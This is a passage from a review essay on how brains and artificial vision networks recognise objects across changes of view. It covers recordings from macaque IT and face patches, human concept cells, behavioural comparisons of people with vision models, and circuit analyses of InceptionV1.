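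The timing followed the same order. Classifiers that had to generalise across size did best at 100 milliseconds, those that had to generalise across position at 120, and those for tilt and viewpoint later still. Tilt and viewpoint peaked later than size in at least 96 percent of the random samples of neurons, but later than position in only 78 and 84 percent.

The result for tilt fits poorly with one explanation of why viewpoint is hard, which is that the pooling proof does not cover rotation in depth. The proof treats tilting a flat picture exactly like shifting it, yet tilt behaved like viewpoint rather than position. A system must acquire tilted templates before it can pool over them, and perhaps monkeys rarely see animals or cars at a slant. The order does not come from the earliest stages of vision, since a trained convolutional network reproduced it but a model of V1 did not.

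### The face patches

The clearest evidence that invariance builds up from one area to the next comes from faces. A monkey's IT contains several face patches, small regions where many neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. In 2010 Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao compared the patches using pictures of 25 people. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* lists the eight views of each person: frontal, left and right half-profile, left and right full profile, head up, head down, and the back of the head.

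Neurons in the middle patches, ML and MF, responded to whole faces from particular angles. Neurons in AL, a patch further forward, tended to respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. Neurons in AM, the patch furthest forward, distinguished individuals largely regardless of view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, which also found mirror-symmetric tuning in artificial networks, describes AM as view-invariant, while *Representational geometry* calls it "almost view-invariant".

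The four cup units show how a mirror-symmetric stage could arise. A further unit that adds the outputs of the 90° and 270° units gives 1.0 for either side of the cup and 0.4 for the front or back, so it distinguishes a side view from a front view but not left from right. A later unit could then pool over the remaining differences between views. Logothetis and colleagues had already found five neurons that preferred two opposite views of a wire object, and those views happened to look like mirror images.

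This sequence fits theories in which invariance comes from pooling over stored views, and responses start later in each successive face patch. Neither fact shows that AM gets its invariance by pooling signals from AL. Faces are also a favourable case for such theories, so the brain may not process other objects, such as cups, in the same stages.

The evidence in people is less clear. *Representational geometry* reports mirror-symmetric responses in many higher visual areas, including both the occipital face area and the fusiform face area. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* cites a study that found them in the fusiform area but not the occipital one. It also cites objections that simple image properties could produce the same pattern. It is also unclear what the anterior face patches in macaques respond to. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features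 drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, argue that local features account for the identity responses there. In a test with only 25 people, a neuron that detects one person's eyebrows from several angles would look much like a neuron that recognises the person.

### A code that switches

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that neurons in the face patches change their preferences during a response. Most of the analyses above assume that these preferences stay the same. The team recorded from the patches ML and AM in three monkeys, using up to 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for the main analyses. They described each picture by 60 numbers taken from a late layer of the convolutional network AlexNet, and modelled each neuron's response as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define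 the neuron's preferred axis, which is the direction in the space of those numbers along which its firing increases.

For objects, the axis stayed the same throughout the response and pointed towards faces, so the more face-like an object was, the more the neuron fired. For faces, the axis started out in the same direction, but about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, it changed in less than 20 milliseconds. On the two main dimensions of the space, it reversed in 62 percent of ML neurons and 57 percent of AM neurons. At the same time, the neurons became sensitive to finer differences between faces. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to identifying whose it is.

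The switch also appeared in the raw firing rates and with a different network trained on faces, so it does not depend on AlexNet. Strong firing alone does not explain it, because some pictures of headless bodies drove the neurons harder than some faces did without causing a switch. The switch came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM cannot have caused it in ML. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections within each patch are responsible, and they reproduced a reversal in a simple model whose units inhibit each other.

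Classifiers fitted to the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and vice versa. A brain area that read these neurons with one fixed set of weights would face the same difficulty. Averaging over time can even erase a preference. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for wide-set eyes and 10 for close-set eyes in the first half of its response, then 10 and 20 in the second half. Its average is 15 in both cases, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the neuron is invariant to eye spacing.

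A readout with separate weights for early and late responses avoids the problem, and Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces well that way. Ratan Murty and Arun's classifiers also avoid it, because they fitted a separate one to each 20-millisecond slice. The correlations they computed over the first 200 milliseconds are more likely to be affected, though mainly if ordinary objects also cause switches. Ordinary objects did not cause switches in the face patches. Elsewhere in IT, many neurons changed their axis for the stimuli they preferred, but usually less strongly and less consistently than in the face patches.

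The human faces were all frontal, so these results don't show that the late code tolerates changes of view better. The switch happens at about the time Ratan Murty and Arun saw identity across views emerge, but nobody has shown that the two are the same event.

### Concept cells in people

The medial temporal lobe lies beyond the ventral stream. It includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming memories of events. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and the patient can look at pictures while the electrodes record.

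Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from neurons in eight patients. In a first session they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had evoked a response. They made 993 recordings, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons whose signals they could not separate. Of these recordings, 132 showed a response to at least one picture, and 51 showed a response to varied pictures of the same person or thing.

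One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. In a third recording, a group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response matched what the patient thought the building was.

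Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. The name suggests one cell per concept, an idea that Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly rejected. Eight of their 51 invariant recordings showed responses to two different people or things. Suppose also that a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and that each neuron responds to just one of them. A session with 94 pictures would then include the right picture for fewer than one neuron in a hundred. Yet 13 percent of the recordings showed a response to something, far more than this would predict, even allowing for the many recordings that combined several neurons. Each neuron probably responds to many things that the patient was not shown.

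Researchers currently disagree about what the things that one of these neurons responds to have in common. Some have proposed that many of these neurons are "feature neurons", which respond to faces or objects that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reply that the link is learned association. They object that the study behind the proposal showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, so many of the responses could be false positives. They also argue that the responses come too late to be part of visual perception, at 438 milliseconds for neurons that preferred a single person.

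The first objection is good. The second is weaker, because a late memory signal could still be organised by visual similarity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga give the example of a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who look little alike but both played opponents in the *Rocky* films. It did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. This fits learned association, but a researcher could find some connection between almost any two celebrities afterwards.

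Written names provide a better test, since a name looks nothing like a face. In 2005, only eight of the 132 responsive recordings passed it. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,415 recordings from 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the matching name. Visual similarity cannot explain those 86, but it could explain many of the other 228. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* adds evidence of broader preferences, describing neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that encode semantic features, in tests with 500 pictures from up to 50 categories.

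Niediek and colleagues also had patients learn a short story built from the pictures and then recall it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while the patient was still trying to remember it. These cells are invariant in a much stronger sense than anything in IT, because they can respond without an image of the object. But recognition probably doesn't depend on them. Their responses start about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, long after identity is available in IT. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also note that people who have lost parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive images normally.

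### What limits the recordings

The experiments on viewpoint in IT used few objects, mostly isolated on a plain background. Ratan Murty and Arun tested 45 objects in two views, then 10 objects in a wider range of conditions, and Okamura and colleagues compared only four similar objects at a time. A neuron that seems to prefer one object in such a set may be responding to a feature that no other object in the set has. Large sets have taken a long time to test. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) describes recording from 674 neurons, one or two at a time, over several months to collect responses to 1,084 pictures.

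The researchers built most of the populations in these studies by combining neurons recorded on different days. This loses any fluctuations that the neurons share, which can help or hinder a readout. In 2015 Ratan Murty and Arun called the accuracy of a combined population a lower bound on the information in the real one, but in 2017 they called it an upper bound.

New electrodes are easing this problem. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a probe that records from 384 sites at once, deep in a monkey's brain. Earlier probes of a similar kind recorded from at most 64. They recorded 446 neurons simultaneously in one session, and 3,029 in another by switching between five sections of the probe. Shi and colleagues used these probes in the face patches.

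Recording from more neurons will not show whether the animal uses the code. In the experiments by Ratan Murty and Arun and by Shi and colleagues, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on one spot and did not need to recognise the pictures. Shi and colleagues cite work in which stimulating the face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. This links the patches to perceiving faces, but not to recognising them from new angles. A direct test would be to silence IT either before or after its view-invariant code for identity emerges, and compare how well a monkey recognises objects from familiar and unfamiliar angles.

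## Behavioural tests of people and networks

In most of the IT recordings, the monkeys only had to look at the pictures. In a behavioural test, an experimenter shows an object under a changed viewing condition, asks what it is or which pictures match, and counts the mistakes. People and networks can take the same test. A correct answer shows that information about identity reaches the output as well as being present inside the system.

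### Objects in unusual poses

By 2024, networks outscored people on several standard recognition benchmarks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks would do as well with objects that were upside down, on their side or pointing at the camera. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, including a violin, a stretcher and a lawnmower, both upright and rotated, with no background to provide clues. For each image, the viewer chose between two names, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

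Twenty-four people took the test, once with unlimited time and once with a glimpse of either 40 or 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues also tested five networks that only classify images and seven models that handle text as well. Some of the scores, in percent correct, were:

| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
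| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The best of the five classifiers, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures but scored only 70.1 percent on turned objects. All five scored at least 91 percent on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the test pictures did not cause the low scores.

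The test was harder for networks than random poses would have been, because Ollikka and colleagues selected the pictures using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified 45 of the 96 turned ones. EfficientNet also supplied the wrong names. Networks tend to share mistakes, and the five classifiers averaged 54.2 percent on the pictures EfficientNet got wrong but 80.0 percent on those it got right. People scored close to 100 percent on both sets. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses. Weighting the classifiers' two scores by that rate gives an estimate of about 76 percent for random poses, which is a smaller drop but still a large one.

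Gemini was the exception, and the reason is unclear. The prompts for Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude all contained both names, which would let a model reconsider a first impression, so this alone does not explain Gemini's result. Among the other networks, Ollikka and colleagues saw no clear benefit from architecture, training method or number of training images. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do.

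Limiting the viewing time hurt people much more when the object was turned. The brain keeps processing a picture after a 40-millisecond glimpse ends, since signals take about 100 milliseconds to get through much of IT. But half a second of flickering noise followed each picture, and such a mask probably interrupts later processing, including signals from higher visual areas back to lower ones. Eye movements could also help people with a difficult pose, but they take longer than 150 milliseconds to contribute, and by then accuracy had already risen from 69.8 to 88.4 percent. The timing fits the recordings by Ratan Murty and Arun, in which identity across views emerged late in the response, though neither experiment shows that the two effects have the same cause.

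At 40 milliseconds people scored about as well as the image classifiers, so a quick glance might work much as a network does. If so, people and networks should fail on the same pictures. Some agreement comes from luck. Two viewers who are each right 70 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 58 percent of pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Ollikka and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called error consistency,

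$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two viewers agreed on 79 percent of pictures, $\kappa$ would be 0.21/0.42, or 0.5.

Networks agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with people. They labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas people had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline could have been a lampshade. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because a viewer who often guesses will agree poorly with everyone. Each human "viewer" in this analysis combined the answers of three people, who each saw a third of the pictures once and very briefly.

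### Matching views side by side

Someone who can't name an object may still see that two pictures show the same one. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used an odd-one-out task that doesn't require naming objects. Each trial contains two pictures of one object from different viewpoints (A and A′) and one picture of another object (B), and the task is to pick out B. The objects range from chairs and cars to abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online.

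The main network in the comparison was VGGT, a vision transformer that learned from sets of images, each set showing one scene from several places. It predicts where each camera stood and how far away the surface at each pixel is. Nobody trained it to compare objects, so Bonnen and colleagues obtained its answers indirectly, from the confidence that it attaches to each depth estimate. For a single pixel, a simplified version of the training penalty is

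$$c\,e - \alpha \log c,$$

where $e$ is the error in depth, $c$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. The penalty is smallest when $c = \alpha/e$, so if the expected error doubles, the best confidence halves.

Two views of the same object help determine each other's depth, so VGGT's confidence should be higher for A with A′ than for either with B. Suppose its average confidence is 8 for A and A′, 3 for A and B, and 4 for A′ and B. Averaging the two pairs that contain each picture gives 5.5 for A, 6 for A′ and 3.5 for B, so B counts as the odd one out.

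VGGT scored 83.0 percent and people 78.9 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. DINOv2-Large, a self-supervised transformer that processes each image separately, scored 28.5 percent. Each trial offered three pictures, so these scores correspond to about 89, 86 and 52 percent of trials correct. Bonnen and colleagues conclude that learning from multiple views is enough for human-level perception of 3D shape. But DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3 also learned from multiple views and did not reach human level, so something else about VGGT must matter too.

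The claim that VGGT "matches" people is based on a test across 21 sets of conditions, which found no significant difference ($p$ = 0.110) but does not prove equality. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from VGGT being 1 point worse than people to 9 points better. The data therefore make a substantial human advantage unlikely, but do not rule out a substantial advantage for VGGT.

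Trials that were hard for people also tended to be hard for VGGT. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues subtracted VGGT's average confidence in the other two pairs from its confidence in the matching pair. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin, which is 4.5 in the example above. Human accuracy rose from 63.0 percent in the lowest group to 92.5 percent in the highest. For each trial, they also identified the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers from which the activations consistently indicated the right picture. Each additional layer was associated with about 31 milliseconds of extra human response time.

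Across the groups, the correlations were about 0.8 for both accuracy and response time. Averaging over a group removes most of the noise in individual trials, so VGGT predicts any one response less well than these figures suggest. After Bonnen and colleagues controlled for confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was 0.159, so layer accounts for about 2.5 percent of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that the link may arise because the same trials are hard for both people and the network, and not because both use the same method. People took three to four seconds and could move their eyes, whereas the network processed each pair in a single pass.

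### An invariant code or a good comparison

None of this requires VGGT to have an invariant code. The definition $f(gx) = f(x)$ describes a response to one image, but attention in VGGT lets the patches of one picture take in information from the other, so the activations for A depend on whether it is paired with A′ or B. In examples that Bonnen and colleagues inspected, a point on A drew mainly on the same part of the object in A′. A person could compare two photographs of a bent wire similarly, bend by bend, without any view-independent idea of its whole shape.

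The comparison with DINOv2 does not settle the question either, because the training, the scoring, and whether the network processes the images together all differ. DINOv2 encoded each image separately, and the odd one out was the image whose code was least similar to the others.

VGGT also uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage. Bonnen and colleagues describe this stage as frozen, meaning that training VGGT did not change its weights. If so, DINOv2's activations already contained all the information VGGT used to tell the objects apart, and DINOv2 scored low because a simple comparison of codes could not extract it. A fairer test would compare separate codes from both networks, or apply a matching procedure to DINOv2's patches too.

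The human scores have the same ambiguity, since people saw all three pictures together and had time to look back and forth between them. Naming a rotated violin, by contrast, requires the viewer to connect it with something in memory.

### Turned or mirrored

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler introduced the classic test of comparing views. They showed people pairs of figures made of blocks and asked whether the second figure was a rotated copy of the first or a rotated mirror image. People took longer to answer as the angle between the figures grew.

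Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, adapted this test for four families of vision transformers: supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. For every layer, they averaged the activations over all patches and trained a small classifier to tell turned pairs from mirrored ones, rather than having the network answer directly. The task had several versions, including block figures, written words and tabletop scenes with fruit, each with 20,000 pairs.

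When the block figures turned only about a vertical axis, every network had at least one layer that supported the task to some extent. CLIP and the DINO networks did better than the supervised ViT overall, and mostly did best in their middle layers. When the viewpoint could change freely, only the largest DINOv3 showed any success, and only around layer 18. The title's claim that large models can solve mental rotation therefore holds mainly for the easier versions. Accuracy was lower for harder rotations. Mason and colleagues compare this with the longer response times of people in the older experiments, but they tested no people.

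Success at telling rotated copies from mirror images doesn't show that a code is equivariant. Mason and colleagues argue that it does, because a fully invariant code would discard the pose that the task requires. But a code could ignore rotation completely and still register handedness, since a left-hand glove remains a left-hand glove however it turns. Such a code would solve every pair, because rotated copies would give identical activations and mirror images would give different ones. The activations themselves provide better evidence of equivariance. In a layer that supported the task, the activations for one block figure traced a smooth loop as the figure made a full turn.

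Training may explain part of the decline in the last layers. The supervised ViT and the DINO networks learned from pictures randomly flipped left to right, and were rewarded for giving the same label or a similar output whether or not a picture was flipped. That teaches a network to ignore the difference the task tests. Flips can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv3 also trained with them yet kept more of the information in its final layers than most of the other networks.

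### Parts that stay recognisable

A network may also keep track of an object's parts from view to view. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested this with photographs of 15 kinds of object, including sofas, toilets and toy dragons. They stored the activations for patches of photographs taken from certain angles, with the name of the object in each patch. They then labelled each patch of a photograph from a new angle using the 30 stored patches with the most similar activations. The score is the area shared by an object's predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover.

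DINOv3 did best of seven networks. It scored 0.809 with stored views every 30 degrees, and 0.773 with only one stored view and test views up to 90 degrees away. Its score fell by about 4 percent, compared with 7 percent for CLIP and 31 percent for TIPS. TIPS was also the only network with a sudden drop, losing more than a tenth of its original score between 15 and 30 degrees.

These losses look small beside those in the test of unusual poses, but this task is easier because, as Lilova and colleagues describe it, the same individual objects appear in the stored and the new photographs. A patch of a patterned sofa can therefore be matched by its pattern, without any information about the sofa's shape.

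A network's predictions can be stable over a wide range of angles and still change when the image shifts slightly. Lilova and colleagues cite work by Shifman and Weiss, who moved images by a single pixel and found that predictions from networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 changed in up to 40 percent of cases. A small change in the activations can be enough to reverse a prediction that was nearly a tie.

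### Shape and surface

A network can also identify an object correctly from every side by relying on a feature that hardly changes with viewpoint. Fur looks much the same on both sides of a cat, so a network that detects fur may recognise the cat in many poses while using little information about its shape.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested how much people and more than 200 networks depend on overall shape, and published the comparison in *iScience* in 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others kept only a surface pattern, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but destroyed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures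 across all conditions, and people outperformed the networks whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on images with text came closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged in isolation.

In a further experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. The black silhouettes are better evidence than these images because they contain no competing pattern. A cat-shaped area full of crosses also contains a grid of crosses, and training to name photographs does not teach a network that the outline is the intended answer.

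*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar gap for pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Without shading or other cues to depth, five leading networks gave the correct shape in 35 percent of trials and the correct texture in 27 percent. People, who were told to go by one or the other, scored 87 percent for shape and 56 percent for texture. The instructions helped people but cannot explain the whole difference, because the networks' correct answers for shape and texture together come to only about 61 percent. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that networks also differ among themselves in how far they process whole shapes. An average over several networks can therefore be misleading.

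### Which parts rats use

Experimenters can find out which parts of an object an animal relies on by covering the picture with a mask that has random holes. If rats tend to answer correctly when the tip of one arm of the object is visible and wrongly when it is hidden, they must be relying on that tip. Repeating this with many masks produces a map of the important regions for each view of the object.

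*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025) used such maps to compare six rats with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The rats had learned to tell a three-armed "tripod" from another object. Muratore and colleagues blurred and shifted the images to imitate a rat's eyesight and head movements, then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations.

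They measured the overlap between the maps for two views in two ways. Raw overlap compares positions on the screen. Aligned overlap first undoes the change of view, so it compares positions on the object. An animal that always recognised a cup by its handle would have almost no raw overlap after the cup moved across the screen, but nearly complete aligned overlap.

For the rats, the raw overlap was close to zero and the aligned overlap was about 0.3, so the two views shared about 30 percent of the combined important area. VGG-16 did not exceed 0.2 in any layer. An idealised observer that had stored every view reached about 0.6. The rats therefore used the same parts of the object more consistently than the network did, though far from perfectly.

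Accuracy alone would have given a different impression. In an earlier experiment that varied size and viewpoint, the rats found some combinations harder than others, and classifiers on VGG-16's middle layers showed much the same pattern (correlation about 0.8). The network needed its last layers to do as well as the rats only when masks covered part of the object.

The maps depend on how the experimenter makes them. With masks, the rats' maps hardly resembled the network's. With a second method, which changed the shape of the tripod at random and left everything visible, the correlation between rat and network maps rose to about 0.7, compared with almost 0.9 between the maps of different rats. Some of the difference in the first experiment may therefore reflect how VGG-16 responds to masks, which are rare in its training photographs, rather than how it recognises a whole tripod.

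### What an answer leaves open

A viewer's answer can stay the same while the activations behind it change, as with the four cup units. A perfect score could come from an invariant code, a set of stored views or a point-by-point comparison.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because a network that misnames a turned violin may have lost the relevant information or may still have it in a form that its last layer does not use. In the mental-rotation study, the middle layers contained information that had largely gone by the end, so a test of the network's final output would have underestimated what it had computed in earlier layers.

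Better test designs can rule out some explanations for good performance. Showing the pictures one after another, with a delay, makes a point-by-point comparison much harder, and using unfamiliar objects prevents the viewer from relying on stored views. Withholding some views of a category during training tests whether a network can generalise to those views from other categories. Experimenters can also ask people to recognise a network's metamers, images that differ from a reference picture but give the same activations at a chosen stage. If people cannot recognise them, the network's activations at that stage do not capture differences that matter to human vision, even if the network labels ordinary photographs as accurately as people do.

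## Reading single units and the connections between them

Researchers can examine a network more thoroughly than a brain because they can record the activation of every unit and read the weight of every connection. They can test thousands of units in the kinds of ways physiologists test IT neurons, then use the weights to trace how a tolerant unit gets its tolerance.

### Testing a unit

The basic test for invariance starts with an image that strongly activates a unit. The researcher changes one viewing condition in small steps, for example by rotating the image ten degrees at a time, and plots the unit's activation at each step as a tuning curve. A flat curve means the unit is invariant for that image over that range. But a unit that gives 1.0 for everything also has a flat curve, so the researcher must repeat the test with other objects. If the unit stays between 0.9 and 1.0 as a cup rotates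 and never exceeds 0.2 as a bowl or shoe rotates, it is both tolerant and selective, at least among these objects.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on ten units of InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each unit responds to a curved edge at one orientation. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next unit's rose. The ten units covered all orientations apart from a few gaps, much as the four cup units cover a full turn.

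Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, because they could not control the size and colour of curves in photographs. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness. An angle made of two straight lines activated them less than a smooth arc, and rounding off the corner raised the activation, so the units were not simply responding to any edge with the right orientation. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve with only a few widely spaced points would miss these changes.

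### What the strongest images leave out

A quicker way to characterise a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most, or at an image synthesised to activate it as strongly as possible. These images are good evidence of what excites the unit, but they reveal little about how it responds to other images. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.00 for the front of a cup and 0.95 for every other side. Its nine strongest photographs may all show fronts, so the unit will look tuned to one view when it is almost invariant. It is just as easy to mistake a selective unit for an invariant one. The nine photographs may show cups from nine sides even if the unit doesn't respond to hundreds of other cups seen from those same sides, because the collection leaves out photographs that fail to activate it.

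Strong activations are also rare. Cammarata and colleagues found that the unit they studied most closely was active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. To find the real cause, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the unit. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the unit's input, so they show which parts of the image contributed and by how much. The contributions came from curves, such as the rim of the clock.

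One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, also sorted more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The images came from across the whole range of activations. Nearly all the images that activated the unit strongly contained a suitable curve. Over all of ImageNet, though, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55 percent of the unit's total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed. That is plausible, since tracing the contributions revealed faint curves in many of the images, but the unit could still have a minor second role.

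### Copies of one feature

The curve detectors are one of many families in InceptionV1 whose members respond to transformed copies of the same feature. Olah and colleagues found the families by going through the units by hand (automatic methods came later). The copies differ in more ways than rotation:

| Difference between copies | Examples | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | curves, lines, edges | mostly early layers |
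| Size | circles | small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Colour | a spot surrounded by the opposite colour | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Mirror reflection | dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a person beside an animal | middle layers |

The shift from rotated to mirrored copies fits the photographs, in which short edges appear at every angle but dogs mostly face left or right and are rarely upside down. Many families are imperfect. A copy may be missing or have slightly different connections from the rest.

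A later unit can turn such a family into an invariant response by pooling over its members with equal weights, as in the theories of pooling. But here the network learned both the copies and the equal weights in training, rather than having them built in.

In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights covering several positions, so the grids have to rotate along with the copies. Olah and colleagues show this for units that respond to a green spot on purple. Their inputs come from units that each respond to a border between green and purple at one orientation. At the right edge of a green spot, green lies to the left of the border, and at the bottom edge, green lies above it. The spot unit therefore needs positive weights on its right side from units that prefer green on the left, and positive weights at the bottom from units that prefer green above. The trained weights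 follow this pattern, and as the preferred border turns, the positive weights turn with it. In general,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $W_{a \to b}$ is the grid of weights from unit $a$ to unit $b$, and $T$ replaces a unit with its rotated copy and rotates the grid to match. An invariant unit is its own rotated copy, so $T(b) = b$, and every member of the earlier family must connect to it in the same way.

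A round spot looks the same after any rotation, so the network needs little computation to respond to it invariantly. Recognising an object is harder because a unit has to give the same response to images that differ.

### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and many units in InceptionV1 respond to parts of dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how some of these units combine into one that responds to a dog's head whether it faces left or right.

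The network represents left-facing and right-facing heads with separate groups of units over three layers. Units in each group excite later units that prefer the same direction and inhibit those that prefer the opposite direction. Both groups then excite a final unit.

A simplified version shows what the inhibition adds. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If inhibition is as strong as excitation, the final unit computes

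$$u = \max(0,\ l - r) + \max(0,\ r - l) = |l - r|.$$

A left-facing head might give $l = 1.0$ and $r = 0.3$, since its fur and eyes would also fit a right-facing head, so $u = 0.7$. Mirroring the photograph swaps $l$ and $r$ but leaves $u$ unchanged. A jumble of fur, eyes and snouts pointing both ways might give $l = r = 0.8$, so $u = 0$. A unit that just added $l$ and $r$ would also be invariant to mirroring, but it would respond more strongly to the jumble (1.6) than to the dog's head (1.3). Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced the more selective solution.

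The real weights also depend on position. Head units excite the units that respond to a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side. In the last step, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

This arrangement partly solves the problem of rotation in depth, which the pooling proof does not cover because turning an object is not an operation on its photograph. Mirroring is a reversible operation on the photograph. Because a dog's head is nearly symmetrical, turning it from left profile to right profile changes the photograph in almost the same way as mirroring. The arrangement would fail for a cup with a logo on one side, and it does not connect a profile with a frontal view. Neurons in the face patch AL, which respond alike to left and right profiles, could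 get their tuning from similar connections.

### How far to trust hand-picked circuits

Anyone who searches thousands of units for tidy patterns will find some, so a few good examples are weak evidence about the network as a whole. The evidence is also stronger for some examples than for others. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their account of how the units work. The result closely imitated the original units, which would have been impossible if the account were badly mistaken. The evidence for the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In* is weaker because it comes mainly from reading the weights. Parts of the head also influence the later units through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. The obvious test is to edit the weights and see whether the response changes as predicted, but *Zoom In* leaves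 this to a later article.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues checked their judgement in a different way, by training a new network loosely modelled on InceptionV1. Half its units had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. If the families they had picked out by eye were real, the new network should learn the same features. At a comparable layer, they found curve detectors again, along with units for object boundaries, sharp bulges in an outline and fur parting in a particular direction.

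The new network's design guaranteed rotated copies, so the only evidence is which features it copied, since it could easily have learned others. But the researchers again judged the resemblance by eye. They had also made no effort to tune the network and called its accuracy "abysmal", so the check is better evidence about early features than about how a good network recognises objects.

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that responded only to cars, but the next layer spread its output over several units that mainly responded to dogs. They suggest that sharing units lets the network use fewer of them, and causes little confusion because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

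Polysemantic units make claims of invariance harder to assess. The cat-and-car unit and the dog-head unit have the same basic structure, since each combines several different cases into one response. People call the dog-head unit invariant because they know that both of its cases are dogs, but the form of the weights does not distinguish it from the cat-and-car unit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a way to separate the cases by removing connections until only those responsible for a unit's response to particular images remain. In a tuning test, the main protection is to use many different objects, because showing a cat from every angle would not reveal that the unit also responds to cars.

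### Scale in ResNet18

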